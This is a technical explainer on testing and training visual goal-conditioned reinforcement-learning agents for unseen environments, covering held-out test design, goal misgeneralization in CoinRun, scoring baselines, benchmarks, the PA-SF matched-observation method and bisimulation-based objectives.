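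The held-out values determine how hard the test is. If an agent trains at light intensities of 0.4 and 0.8, a test at 0.6 requires interpolation and a test at 1.2 requires extrapolation. Averaging the two results could hide a complete failure at 1.2. Textures have no such order, and for them the experimenter should hold out whole textures or videos, not just new crops or frames from those used in training. Cherepanov and colleagues changed exactly one parameter between training and test in each of their 34 pairs of settings, so they could attribute any drop in performance to that parameter. Tests that change several factors together are still useful afterwards, because an agent may tolerate each change alone but not the combination.

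A method's settings should be tuned on a separate set of environments. Han and colleagues tuned theirs on validation environments and tested on others. If the same environments are used for both, the test scores influence the agent's design, and the test environments are no longer truly unseen.

### Breaking accidental links with the goal

An agent can succeed throughout training by following something that only accompanies the goal. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to pass obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the coin always there, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent received only the game's image, with no goal input. In the tests it still crossed the levels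 competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

The training levels varied widely in layout, but the coin was always in the same place, so "move right" and "reach the coin" earned exactly the same reward. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the failure became much rarer. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. A maze task needed more variation. An agent trained to find cheese near the upper right corner kept relying on that location until the region containing the cheese was quite large. The amount of variation needed in one task is therefore a poor guide to the amount needed in another.

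A policy that receives a goal as input can still learn to rely on the table's appearance instead. Suppose the goals on a pale table all lie on the left and those on a dark table all lie on the right. The policy can then choose the side from the table alone and ignore the goal photograph, and it will fail when a goal lies on the left of the dark table. Drawing starting positions and goals from the same distribution on every table prevents this.

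When goals are images, the agent receives one picture of the current state and one of the goal. If hindsight relabelling takes the goal image from the same episode, both pictures always show the same table. An agent trained only on such pairs never has to compare a puck on pale wood with a puck on dark wood. If users will supply goal photographs taken elsewhere, training should include mismatched pairs, as *Attacca* did with its goal images from other worlds. In a simulator, the experimenter can produce these pairs by rendering the goal state again on a different table.

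### Four combinations of scene and goal image

Because the agent receives two images, a new background can enter through either one. This gives four test conditions.

| Background under the camera | Background in the goal image | What the condition isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | Whether the agent has learned the task |
| New | Familiar | Errors in reading the current scene |
| Familiar | New | Errors in reading the goal |
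| New | New | The combined effect, including errors that cancel |

When only one background is new, the two images show different tables. Performance could then drop because the tables differ, even if the encoder handles the new surface as well as any training surface. The baseline should therefore use two different familiar tables rather than the same one twice. An agent that fails this baseline has a problem with mismatched images that is unrelated to unseen environments.

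The condition with two new backgrounds also has two versions. If both images show the same new table, a constant error in the latent cancels, and the agent may do better than when only one does. If they show different new tables, the errors may not cancel. A moving background is always a partial mismatch, because the goal image is a single frame, while the scene keeps changing.

### Scoring

The score should use the puck's true coordinates rather than latent distance. If the encoder collapses, latent distance is zero everywhere, so every episode would count as a success.

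True coordinates give both a final distance and a success rate, which can lead to very different conclusions. In KAGE-Bench, success means covering 490 units of a level in which an optimal run covers about 500. Changes such as a shift in brightness or hue reduced the average distance covered by only 11.7%, but the success rate fell from 83% to 11%. A run that ends slightly short of the threshold counts as a failure, even though it may barely change the average distance. A few pucks falling off the table can also make an average look poor, so both measures are worth reporting.

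Both measures need a comparison with an agent that does not use the relevant information. *CoinRun* (2023) tested an agent that collected randomly placed coins in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected them in 55.50%, so most of the coins may have been on the agent's path anyway. Cherepanov and colleagues found that a policy of always running right and jumping completed 59% of their levels. For the puck, the equivalent comparisons are with an arm that never moves and with a trained agent that receives the wrong goal photograph. If the wrong photograph hardly changes the score, the agent is not using its goal.

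At the other end of the scale, an agent trained directly in the test environment shows what is achievable there. If d is the average final distance, one can express an agent's result as the share of the gap that it closes:

(d_baseline − d_agent) / (d_baseline − d_reference)

The Skew-Fit baseline leaves the puck 0.086 units from its target, and the single-environment reference agent leaves it 0.054 units away, so an agent that scores 0.070 has closed half the gap. But Han and colleagues list the reference agent's score with the training results, so it does not show how hard the test tables are. On a table where the puck is barely visible, even an agent trained there might reach only 0.068, and a score of 0.070 would then be nearly as good as possible.

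The number of seeds, or independent training runs, limits how confident we can be in a comparison. Han and colleagues used seven, Cherepanov and colleagues used ten, and de Oliveira and colleagues used five, which they list as a limitation because each run also drew different pictures. If the average distance varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.005, seven runs give a standard error of about 0.002. More episodes from the same trained agent cannot replace more runs, and neither can replace more test tables. A thousand episodes on one dark table give a very precise measure of performance on that table but little evidence about performance on another.

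The score also depends on when in training the experimenter measures it. Cherepanov and colleagues record each run's best score at any point in training, even in the test setting, to estimate how much transfer a method could achieve. This overestimates how well a deployed agent would perform, because nobody could pick the best moment without the test scores. The highest of many noisy measurements also tends to exceed the agent's true performance. Using validation environments to choose when to take the test score avoids both problems.

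### What existing benchmarks vary

Most benchmarks vary either the goals or the appearance of the environment, but not both. Han and colleagues varied both by adding new surfaces and backgrounds to the multiworld tasks. OGBench is a widely used benchmark for learning to reach goals from recorded data. For example, *Dual Advantage Fields* (Zemtsov, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) used 20 of its locomotion, manipulation and puzzle tasks, with states instead of images as input. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes OGBench's environments as fixed.

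The Distracting Control Suite and the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, both from 2021, keep the standard simulated control tasks, in which the agent has no goal input, and change what the camera shows. The DMControl Generalization Benchmark has easy and hard versions of its video backgrounds, as *Dream to Generalize* (2025) describes. Realistic ManiSkill, which *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* also used, sets robot manipulation tasks in real indoor scenes.

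| Benchmark | Goals | Changes in appearance | Main omission for this purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| multiworld, as adapted by Han and colleagues | Many, given as images | Backgrounds, table textures, objects; unseen videos in tests | Separate scores for new scenes and new goal images |
| OGBench | Many | None | Unseen appearance |
| Distracting Control Suite | One per task | Backgrounds, colours, camera | Goal input |
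| DMControl Generalization Benchmark | One per task | Random colours, video backgrounds | Goal input |
| KAGE-Bench | One | 34 single-factor changes | Goal input |
| Sliding Puzzles Gym | One fixed arrangement | The picture on the tiles | Goal input; the picture is not a nuisance |
| stable-worldmodel | Many, as states or images | Colours, lighting, shapes and physical properties | A ready-made separation of nuisances from other changes |

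The platform of Maes and colleagues comes closest to combining arbitrary goals with held-out appearance. It extends existing tasks, including some from OGBench, with properties that the user can vary or fix, such as the floor colour and light intensity in one OGBench cube task. Its case study uses Push-T, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position, and tests trained agents with colours they have not encountered. The combination has therefore existed since 2026, but the user still has to choose the factors carefully, because some of them, such as the block's shape and the friction of some surfaces, can change the best action. Testing all four conditions also requires setting the goal image's background separately from the scene's.

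Two versions of the case study show how much depends on the baseline. In *stable-worldmodel-v1*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested DINO-WM, an agent that plans with a world model built on a pre-trained image encoder. They reported a baseline of 94% success with nothing changed, and 10% with a new background colour. The later version repeats the 10% and the other scores under changed conditions, but gives a baseline of 20%. The apparent drop from a new background therefore shrinks from 84 percentage points to 10. A likely explanation is that the goals differed. The first version also reports that success fell to 12%, with no change in appearance, when the goals came from a random policy's trajectories instead of expert demonstrations. A fair comparison has to use the same starts and goals on every background.

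### A protocol for the puck task

For the robot arm and the puck, a complete test could run as follows.

1. Define the goal as the puck's position, and ignore the arm's position in the goal photograph when scoring. Vary only the table's texture. Keep the friction, camera, lighting and puck the same, and replay identical actions on every table to confirm that the puck moves identically. Exclude any texture on which the puck is hard to see.
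2. Use three textures for training, two for validation and five for testing. Draw starting positions and goals from the same distribution on every training table, and take the goal photograph from a randomly chosen training table.
3. Fix 50 pairs of starting positions and goals for testing, none of which the agent can solve by leaving the puck alone. Use the same 50 for every agent and every combination of tables.
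4. Test each trained agent on all combinations of scene and goal photograph from the three training and five test tables. That makes 64 combinations and 3,200 episodes. At 50 steps each, they take 160,000 steps, less than half of the 400,000 after which Han and colleagues scored their pushing agents.
5. Record the final distance and the success rate, with a success radius fixed in advance. Compare them with the results of a motionless arm, of the same agent with wrong goal photographs, and of agents trained directly on each test table.
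6. Repeat the training with ten seeds. Choose settings and stopping points on the validation tables only, and report each test table separately as well as the average.

Suppose the average final distance is 0.060 when the camera image and the goal photograph show the same training table, and 0.062 when they show different training tables. If a new table under the camera raises the distance to 0.090, but a new table in the photograph raises it only to 0.065, the agent can evidently locate a resting puck on the new surface. The problem is then more likely to involve something that matters only in the current scene, such as the position of the arm.

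If a new table in either image alone raises the distance to 0.090, but the same new table in both gives 0.066, the table probably shifts the two latents by a similar amount, so the errors cancel. That agent would work well if the user photographs the goal on the table in use, but badly if the photograph comes from another room.

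## Training on matched observations of the same state

When the puck is in the same position on all three training tables, the three images should have the same latent. An experimenter who can set up such matched observations can train the encoder to give them the same latent. Han and colleagues built a method on this idea, Perfect Alignment for Skew-Fit (PA-SF). It changes how the encoder learns but keeps most of the underlying agent, Skew-Fit.

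### The agent underneath

*Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) builds on the agent of Nair and colleagues, which learns an encoder from camera images, uses latent distance as its reward and generates its own practice goals. *Skew-Fit* was designed to correct a fault in those goals. An untrained arm seldom touches the puck, so most stored images show the puck at its starting point. An agent that draws goals from those images mostly practises leaving the puck alone, so its new experience resembles the old. In the paper's door-opening task, the uncorrected agent generated goals in which the door was always closed.

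The encoder is half of a variational autoencoder. It maps an image x to a normal distribution over latents with mean μ(x). A second network, the decoder D, reconstructs the image from a latent z drawn from that distribution. Training minimises

½‖x − D(z)‖² + β · KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution lies from a standard normal one. Pong and colleagues fix the variance and learn only the mean, so KL equals ½‖μ(x)‖² plus a constant. Anything the latent encodes moves μ(x) away from zero and raises the loss, so it survives training only if it improves the reconstruction by more than it costs. For the pushing task they used images of 48 by 48 pixels, a latent of only four numbers, and β = 20.

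The policy receives the latents of the current image and the goal image. It learns by soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that adds a bonus for varied actions. The reward is again the negative latent distance to the goal. Because the encoder keeps changing during training, the algorithm stores images and recomputes their latents and rewards at every update. Policy training starts only after 10,000 steps, to let the latent space stabilize.

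To favour rare states, Skew-Fit resamples the stored images with weights

w(x) = q(x)^α, with α between −1 and 0

where q(x) is the probability density that the autoencoder assigns to the image. Suppose 90% of the stored images show the puck at its start, 9% show it on the left and 1% show it on the right, and q reflects these shares. With α = −1, each position makes up a third of the resampled set. With α = −½, the shares are about 70%, 22% and 7%. The agent draws its practice goals from this set and trains the autoencoder on it, which over time makes the rare positions less rare. Transitions for training the policy still come uniformly from storage, as *GRIMGEP* (2020), a later method for choosing goals by learning progress, spells out. The exponent needs tuning. Pong and colleagues used −1 for pushing and −½ for the door, while in *GRIMGEP*'s experiments Skew-Fit reached better peak performance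 at −0.25.

In a simulated pushing task, this resampling halved the final distance between the puck and its target. On a real Sawyer arm, Skew-Fit learned in about five and a half hours to open a door to a requested angle with 95% success, without a human-supplied reward or anyone closing the door between attempts.

This scheme does not distinguish the puck from the table. The density q is defined over whole images, so an image can be rare because of where the puck is or because of what is behind it. If a video were playing in the background, the agent could spend its practice on unusual video frames.

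### Getting matched observations by replay

Camera images aren't labeled with the state they show, so training requires another way to identify images of the same state. Han and colleagues do this by assuming that all environments share the same dynamics. They start every training environment in the same state and run the same sequence of actions in each. If the dynamics are deterministic, the state after t actions is the same on all three tables, so the three images taken at step t can be matched without measuring where the puck is.

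The actions could come from an exploration episode on one table. The arm then repeats them on the other two tables, even where the policy would have chosen other actions, because a policy that responds to the surface would move the arm differently and the observations would no longer show the same state.

Dynamics that are only nearly deterministic introduce small errors. If each step adds an independent random displacement with a standard deviation of 0.0005 length units, the states drift apart by about 0.0035 units over 50 steps, which is small compared with final errors of around 0.05. Contact is a bigger problem. If the hand catches the edge of the puck on one table and just misses it on another, every later image in the sequence pairs two different puck positions, and training on those pairs teaches the encoder to merge them. A simulator that can copy the full state from one table to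 another avoids this problem and needs no replay.

Han and colleagues estimate that matched observations make up only about 15% of the data. Their listed settings are one sixth of exploration for most tasks and one third for Door. With 900 episodes of 50 steps, one sixth is 150 episodes. These consist of 50 action sequences, each run on three tables, and yield 2,500 matched sets. The other episodes can run on any table without coordination.

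This efficiency depends on which states the sequences reach. If the arm moves at random and never touches the puck, the matched images show the puck in its starting position all 2,500 times. The encoder then learns to ignore the table for that one puck position, and only the encoder's smoothness can make this generalize to other positions.

### The changes to the encoder's loss

PA-SF adds two losses to the autoencoder's and gives the decoder one more input. The loss that pulls matched latents together is a maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of samples:

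L_match = ‖ average of ψ(z) on table e − average of ψ(z) on table e′ ‖²

The function ψ turns a latent into a list of features. If the list is rich enough, the discrepancy is zero only when the latents have the same distribution on both tables.

Equal distributions do not amount to alignment, as the reversed encoder showed earlier by giving latents 1, 2, 3 on the pale table and 3, 2, 1 on the dark one. Matching the images closes this loophole. Let δ = ψ(z) − ψ(z′) be the difference in features for one matched pair. For a random batch of M matched pairs, the expected loss is

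‖E[δ]‖² + (1/M) · (E‖δ‖² − ‖E[δ]‖²)

which is zero only if δ is zero for every pair that can occur. Take the simplest features, ψ(z) = z. For the reversed encoder, δ is −2, 0 or 2 depending on the puck's position, so the average is zero but the expected loss is 8/(3M). For the encoder that outputs the true position, the loss is zero. If the two batches were drawn independently instead, both encoders would have the same expected loss of 4/(3M), and training could not prefer the correct one. The factor of 1/M also means that the signal from individual pairs is clearest in small batches. With M = 1, the loss is just the squared distance between two matched sets of features.

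A constant encoder also minimizes the matching loss. PA-SF therefore includes a difference loss, which falls as the latents of different observations move apart. If one observation shows a pale table and the other a dark one, the encoder could lower the difference loss by encoding the surface, which works against the matching loss. If both show the same table, the encoder can lower it only by encoding the state. In terms of the bound discussed earlier, the matching loss reduces misalignment and the difference loss increases separation.

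The remaining change is to the decoder, which Han and colleagues give the number of the environment as an extra input. Without that number, the decoder can't draw the right table unless the latent identifies it, so the reconstruction loss would oppose the matching loss. The table would also affect reconstruction far more than the puck, since it may cover most of a 48 by 48 image, while a puck four pixels wide covers only 16 of the 2,304 pixels. Given the environment number, the decoder can learn what each table looks like and needs only the state from the latent. Encoding the surface then no longer improves the reconstruction but still adds to the KL penalty. The environment number only removes a reason to encode the table, though, whereas the matching loss actively penalises encoding it.

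Reconstruction also discourages collapse, because the decoder can place the puck correctly only if the latent encodes its position. But the puck covers few pixels, and the KL penalty and the matching loss both shrink the latents, so reconstruction alone may be too weak to prevent collapse.

### The procedure

Someone reimplementing the method for the puck task would proceed as follows.

1. Build three training tables with identical dynamics and still backgrounds, and number them.
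2. For an ordinary episode, pick a table and draw a goal image for it from the stored images, favouring rare ones. Run the policy on the latents of the camera image and the goal, and store the images, actions and table number.
3. For about one episode in six, reset all three tables to the same starting state and run one action sequence on each. Store the images from each step as a matched set.
4. Train the encoder and decoder at regular intervals on the sum of the autoencoder's loss, the matching loss and the difference loss. The last two have weights, which the experimenter tunes on separate validation tables.
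5. Train the policy on stored transitions. Recompute the latents with the current encoder, replace some of the goals by hindsight relabelling, and use negative latent distance as the reward.
6. After training, freeze everything and discard the decoder. On a new table the agent needs only the encoder and the policy, so the new table needs no number.

Only step 3 requires coordination between tables. The policy's learning rule is unchanged, so any improvement must come from the latents it receives, the rewards computed from them, and the experience it collects as a result.

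### Results on unseen environments

Han and colleagues tested PA-SF on four simulated tasks with the Sawyer arm. In Reach the hand moves to a target position, in Door it pulls a door to a target angle, in Push it moves a puck, and in Pickup it lifts an object. They trained each method in three environments with seven seeds, then scored it in unseen environments, some with videos playing behind the arm. The results for Reach and Door, which illustrate the size of the effect, are average final errors, so lower is better. The oracle is a Skew-Fit agent trained and run in a single environment.

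| Task | Skew-Fit, unseen environments | PA-SF, unseen environments | Oracle | Excess error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.055 | 63% |
| Door | 0.194 | 0.106 | 0.057 | 64% |

The last column is the share of the gap closed, as defined earlier, which is 0.035 out of 0.056 for Reach and 0.088 out of 0.137 for Door. Pong and colleagues measure door angles in radians. Converted to degrees, the Door error falls from about 11 to 6, and the oracle's error is about 3.

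PA-SF removes nearly two thirds of the excess on both tasks, which is a substantial improvement, but it is still 38% above the oracle on Reach and 86% above it on Door. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap is a failure of invariance, because the oracle had an easier problem. PA-SF also differs from Skew-Fit in several ways at once, with matched data, two more losses and a better-informed decoder. Han and colleagues tested versions with parts removed, which give some evidence on whether invariance itself produced the gain.

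Han and colleagues also compared PA-SF with agents based on bisimulation. The bisimulation agents did worse, even though their reward was the true distance between states, while PA-SF had to rely on latent distance. A reward corrupted by the background therefore can't explain their worse performance. The comparison is still uneven, because PA-SF was trained with information about which images matched, and bisimulation is designed to work without it.

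### What replay demands

Resetting the environment is the hardest requirement to meet outside a simulator. Replay works only if every table starts in the same state, down to the position of the puck and the joints of the arm. Skew-Fit did not need such resets. In Pong and colleagues' door tasks, simulated and real, neither the hand nor the door returned to a fixed position between episodes, which allowed the real robot to practise for hours unattended. Han and colleagues' version of the Door task resets after every episode. To collect matched observations from the real door, a person would have to return it to the same angle before each replay and change the background between replays.

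The actions must also be replayable, which rules out most fixed datasets. If a person walked through the scene, a cable snagged or a puck rolled unpredictably, the observations would no longer show the same state, and the mismatch would not be visible in the data. The match is easy to check in simulation, where the coordinates are available, but a real robot would need a separate measurement of the state, which replay was meant to avoid.

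Environment labels are easy to obtain when an experimenter has built the tables, but they are harder to assign to data gathered in ordinary use. If lighting changes gradually through the day, there is no obvious point where one environment ends and the next begins. Relying on labels also restricts training to still backgrounds. One could also give the decoder the number of the current video frame, but that helps only if the same frames recur often enough for the decoder to learn them.

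### Later work with matched images

No one seems to have published an independent rerun of PA-SF in the five years since it appeared, although Han and colleagues released their code with scripts for all four tasks. The notes accompanying the code list six to nine seeds per task, while the paper reports seven. PA-SF's central idea has nevertheless spread, mostly to other kinds of agents and with other ways of obtaining the matched observations.

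*R3L* (2024) also uses replay, but for agents without goal inputs. It runs the same action sequences with the same random seed in two versions of a car-racing game, one with green grass and one with red, or recolours the pixels directly when the visual change is simple. It uses the matched observations to express the latents of separately trained agents in common terms, so that one agent's encoder can be used with another's controller, rather than to train a single invariant encoder. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) builds on this by learning a map from one agent's latents to the other's. Both methods need an encoder already trained on the new appearance, so neither helps an agent on a table it has never seen.

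*Stable Planning through Aligned Representations in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Soltani and Agostinelli, 2026) is the closest successor that uses goal images. Its agent solves the Rubik's Cube and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by planning from a start image to a goal image. Soltani and Agostinelli first train an encoder, whose latents consist of zeros and ones, and a world model on clean images. They then freeze both, alter the clean images by changing features such as the background, lighting and camera angle, and train a separate alignment network to output the clean image's latent when given the altered image. Rounding each output to 0 or 1 removes any error below one half, so the two latents can agree exactly, as perfect alignment requires.

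This design makes the difference loss unnecessary. The targets are fixed and distinct, so a constant output fits them badly. With targets 1, 2 and 3 for the three puck positions, the best constant is 2, and its mean squared error is 2/3. The design also needs no resets or replay, because every altered image comes from a clean one whose state is already fixed. However, the experimenter must be able to produce the relevant alterations artificially.

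The aligned planner solved 89.9% of altered Rubik's Cube problems and 96.3% of altered Sokoban problems. Without the alignment network, the same planner solved every unaltered problem but no altered ones. Soltani and Agostinelli also trained a world model directly on the altered images, and it predicted the next latent correctly only about half the time. These are strong results for matched training, but the alignment network was trained on the same kinds of alteration used in the test. A trial with phone photographs of a real cube, a kind of image the network had never encountered, is a better guide to unseen environments. The planner solved five out of ten, but with so few trials the 95% confidence interval runs from 24% to 76%.

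*UniLatent* (2026) applies the same method to imitation learning, where a policy copies demonstrations and has no goal image. Here, training is meant to remove differences in the robot's body rather than the background. To make each of about 100,000 pairs, a simulator poses two robot arms with their fingertips at the same point and renders each in the same scene. An encoder for the first robot then learns to reproduce the latents that a frozen, pre-trained image encoder gives for the second. Because the simulator computes the joint angles for each pose, the pairs need no replay and cannot drift apart. With a further 10,000 pairs for each task, policies trained on one arm's demonstrations succeeded in 76% of trials on two other arms. Policies that used the same pre-trained encoder without alignment averaged 12%.

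The 64-point difference is unusually clear evidence that alignment helped, because the demonstrations and the type of policy were the same. This evidence doesn't cover changes in background. Both images in a pair show the same background, so an encoder can match its target perfectly while still encoding every detail of the wall. Matching removes only the differences that appear between paired images, and the encoder inherits whatever sensitivities the frozen target has.

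Theory for imitation learning has also moved towards aligning representations state by state. *State-Conditional Adversarial Learning* (2025) defines two visual domains as aligned if, for every state, the encoder produces the same distribution of latents in both. It bounds a policy's imitation loss in the new domain using its loss in the original domain and the remaining misalignment. The definition allows for a moving background, which gives many images per state, whereas PA-SF's still tables give only one. According to the paper, perfect alignment is hard to reach with little data from the new domain. An agent that encounters the fourth table without further learning has no data from it.

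Other recent methods are meant to produce invariance without matched images. Park and colleagues, for example, describe a goal by the number of steps needed to reach it from other states.

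## Training objectives that need no matched observations

Without matched images, training needs other evidence that two observations show the same state. Four families of methods get this evidence from, respectively, the rewards that follow an observation, the actions that connect it to later observations, the time needed to reach it, and the causal links between parts of the scene. Each family merges observations under a different condition, so each loses different information.

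| Family | Two observations count as the same if | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | the same rewards follow from both | Anything that never affects the reward |
| Multi-step inverse models | telling them apart never helps to identify an action | Anything that the agent neither controls nor has to work around |
| Dual goal representations | as goals, they take equally long to reach from everywhere | Anything that does not change the travel time to a goal |
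| Causal abstraction | they differ only in variables with no causal link to the task | Variables outside the learned causal graph |

### Bisimulation and its dependence on the reward

Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to the same groups of bisimilar states. Two states that differ only in whether a puck sits on a pale or a dark table meet this condition, since the table's color changes neither the reward nor the effect of a push. But, as *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* points out, a grouping that keeps every observation separate also meets the condition. The useful grouping is the coarsest one, which merges everything the condition allows.

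Exact groups are impractical for images, because a tiny difference in reward is enough to separate two states. Deep-learning methods use a distance instead. Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, start from a version that follows the actions of the agent's own policy. If the dynamics are deterministic, it reads

d(sᵢ, sⱼ) = |rᵢ − rⱼ| + γ · d(s′ᵢ, s′ⱼ)

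where r is the reward in each state and s′ is the state one step later. The definition is recursive, so the distance adds up all future differences in reward, with later ones discounted.

In the example of the puck in its row of three positions, the puck earns a reward of 1 at every step it spends at the goal. It follows the best policy, and γ = 0.9. If the goal is position 3, the distance between positions 2 and 3 is 1, because the puck earns a reward now only at position 3 and both positions lead to position 3. The distance between 1 and 2 is 0.9 · 1 = 0.9, and the distance between 1 and 3 is 1 + 0.9 · 1 = 1.9. The distance between the same position on two tables is 0, because the rewards never differ.

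If the goal is position 2, the distance between 1 and 3 becomes 0, since the puck is one push away in both cases. An encoder trained for goal 3 is therefore wrong for goal 2, and vice versa, so the bisimulation representation has to be learned again whenever the goal changes. Representing positions 1 and 3 as the same state is also harmful because they require opposite pushes. The original definition avoids this error by comparing the two states under the same action, since a push to the right reaches the goal only from position 1. The version that follows the policy is easier to compute, but it preserves the value of each state without preserving which action to take.

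DBC (Deep Bisimulation for Control, 2021) trains an encoder h so that distances between latents match this recursion. It draws two stored transitions at random and minimises

(‖h(sᵢ) − h(sⱼ)‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ‖h(s′ᵢ) − h(s′ⱼ)‖₂)²

while holding the latents of the next states fixed. Any two transitions will do, so nobody has to find images of the same state. MISA (model-irrelevance state abstraction, 2020) instead trains the encoder to predict rewards and next latents in several environments while hiding which environment an image came from. These are the two bisimulation agents that did worse than PA-SF in the comparison by Han and colleagues.

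Both depend on frequent, correct rewards, but the rewards of goal-conditioned agents are often neither. If 1% of stored transitions earn a reward, about 98% of random pairs have equal rewards. A constant encoder satisfies the equation on all of those pairs, so only the remaining 2% discourage collapse. If the agent computes its reward from the latent distance to a goal photograph, the reward may change with the background. Bisimulation would then preserve the background, because the background predicts the reward.

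### Pairing each state with its goal

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues avoid relearning by comparing tasks instead of states, where a task is a pair of a current state and a goal. Their encoder φ(s,g) takes images of both. The distance between two tasks is again the sum of the differences in reward, with each task's reward computed for its own goal. Closing a red drawer on the left and closing a blue drawer on the right can then have the same latent representation.

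This paired encoder generalizes poorly to new combinations of state and goal, so they train a second encoder ψ on single images, with the requirement that

ψ(g) − ψ(s) = φ(s,g) − φ(g,g)

The last term is the latent of a finished task and should be the same for every goal. The difference between two single-image latents now represents the task of getting from one image to the other. A user can therefore specify a goal by analogy, with a pair of images that shows the same task done to another object. The policy takes ψ(s) for its own scene and φ for the example.

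The tests used a simulated arm. In one task it positioned a drawer, and in a second it also pressed a button that opened another drawer. The drawers varied in position, colour and orientation, with up to four irrelevant objects around them. The agents learned offline from 50,000 transitions recorded from a noisy expert that reached its goal about 80% of the time. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five seeds, for agents with ordinary goal images.

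| Encoder | Drawer | Drawer, with videos | Button and drawer | Button and drawer, with videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned bisimulation | 53.3 | 44.8 | 44.0 | 32.2 |
| Paired encoder only | 26.9 | 26.1 | 35.8 | 25.5 |
| Variational autoencoder | 46.3 | 26.1 | 52.2 | 11.5 |
| None (raw images) | 48.3 | 25.6 | 11.7 | 13.6 |

Playing videos behind the arm lowered the autoencoder's success rate by 20 and 41 percentage points, but that of goal-conditioned bisimulation by only 9 and 12. Only the paired encoder's success rate hardly changed on the drawer task, but it was already low without the videos. When goals were given by analogy, goal-conditioned bisimulation succeeded in 40.3% of attempts without videos and 30.3% with them, while no other method exceeded 28.0% and 14.5%, respectively. The test scenes were new, but Hansen-Estruch and colleagues describe them as coming from the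 same distribution as the training scenes, so the scores are better evidence about learning amid distraction than about transfer to a new kind of background.

The theory behind the method has a gap. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues list as a limitation that the number of steps to the goal partly determines how similar two tasks are. If the only reward is at the goal, the dynamics are deterministic and the policy is optimal, this number alone determines the similarity, because tasks with equally many steps left have identical rewards from then on. Moving the puck from 1 to 2 and moving it from 2 to 1 each take one push, so φ(1,2) must equal φ(2,1). The equation for ψ then requires ψ(2) − ψ(1) = ψ(1) − ψ(2), which holds only if the two latents are equal. The same argument applies to every pair of positions in the row. If training includes both directions equally often, ψ collapses completely,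 because a constant ψ fits the equation best.

The trained encoder clearly did not collapse, or it could not have performed best on the drawer task. Real training only approximates the exact distances, and an expert's recordings may not include every trip in both directions. So neither the good results nor the stated guarantee that ψ suffices for every reward that depends only on the state follows from the metric.

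*Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban, 2026) replaces the earlier method's difference in rewards with the difference in actions. A push to the right and a push to the left are then far apart even if each reaches its goal in one step. The new method applies the paired encoder only to neighbouring states and builds a latent space from these small displacements. The agent learns short skills in that space from recordings of a single maze, and a planner combines the skills in mazes with other layouts.

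The agent reached an average of 52% of its goals across ten settings, compared with 46% for the best rival. Its policy was not trained further, but it used a sample of states from the new maze for planning. Its advantage was large with a simulated four-legged robot, but two rivals did better with a simple point moving through the maze. When Abbasfar and colleagues replaced their own embedding with the 2022 one in one robot maze, success fell from 84% to zero. An ordinary embedding of travel times also scored zero as a replacement, so the result counts against travel-time embeddings in general for this kind of skill learning. These experiments do not test changes in appearance, because the agents received coordinates. A new layout also lies outside the block model, because it changes which movements are possible.

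### Variational bisimulation on held-out videos

VIBES, the method in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, has no explicit distance between states. It trains a world model with two requirements. The current latent and action must predict the reward, and they must predict the next latent as well as the full history of observations does. To check the second requirement, an additional network, the adversary, predicts the next latent from the history. The objective is the expected sum over time of

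log p(next latent | latent, action) − log q(next latent | history) + log p(reward | latent, action)

where q is the adversary. Suppose the encoder omits the puck's velocity but encodes its position. The adversary can estimate the velocity from earlier images and predicts the next position better than the world model does. That difference lowers the objective, so training favours an encoder that includes the velocity.

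These terms do not by themselves remove a video from the latent, because an encoder that retains the whole history also satisfies both requirements. The latent's limited capacity pushes the encoder to discard information. The latent is a fixed-length vector, and training adds a fixed amount of noise to it. This noise also prevents the encoder from meeting the requirements exactly, so the theorem that the best solution is a bisimulation describes an ideal case. The paper uses experiments to support the claim that distractors disappear.

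The main experiment covers six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, none of which has a separate goal input. The agents trained with four background videos and were tested with four others. VIBES had a mean return of 701 out of a maximum of about 1,000. The next best method reached 599, the world-model agent DreamerV3 reached 277, and DBC reached 68. A version of VIBES that reconstructed images instead reached 417. A version without the adversary reached 606, so about two thirds of the improvement over reconstruction came from the rest of the design.

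One of the six tasks, Reacher-easy, resembles goal-reaching because an arm has to touch a marker that appears at a new place in each episode. VIBES scored 930, or 925 without its adversary, while no earlier method exceeded 598. The paper hypothesises that many methods favour the parts of the scene that actions influence, and so represent the marker poorly because the arm cannot move it. VIBES has to encode the marker because the reward depends on it.

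Placing the goal inside the observation also avoids relearning when the marker moves, since a single reward covers every marker position, but it does not help with other kinds of goals. The VIBES encoder gave similar latents to scenes that differed only by rotating the arm and marker together. This is harmless for touching the marker, but pointing the arm north would require distinguishing those scenes. The paper acknowledges that a new reward requires a new representation.

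### Predicting actions from observations several steps apart

Inverse models need no reward. They predict which action the agent took from what came before and after it. The theory assumes an exogenous block Markov decision process, in which each image comes from two hidden parts. The endogenous state s changes deterministically with the agent's actions, and the exogenous state e, such as a video or the light from a window, changes by its own rule:

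s′ = T(s,a), and e′ is drawn from Tₑ(e′|e)

Both parts must be recoverable from each image. This is close to the block model of Han and colleagues, whose environmental factor also does not depend on the state or the actions.

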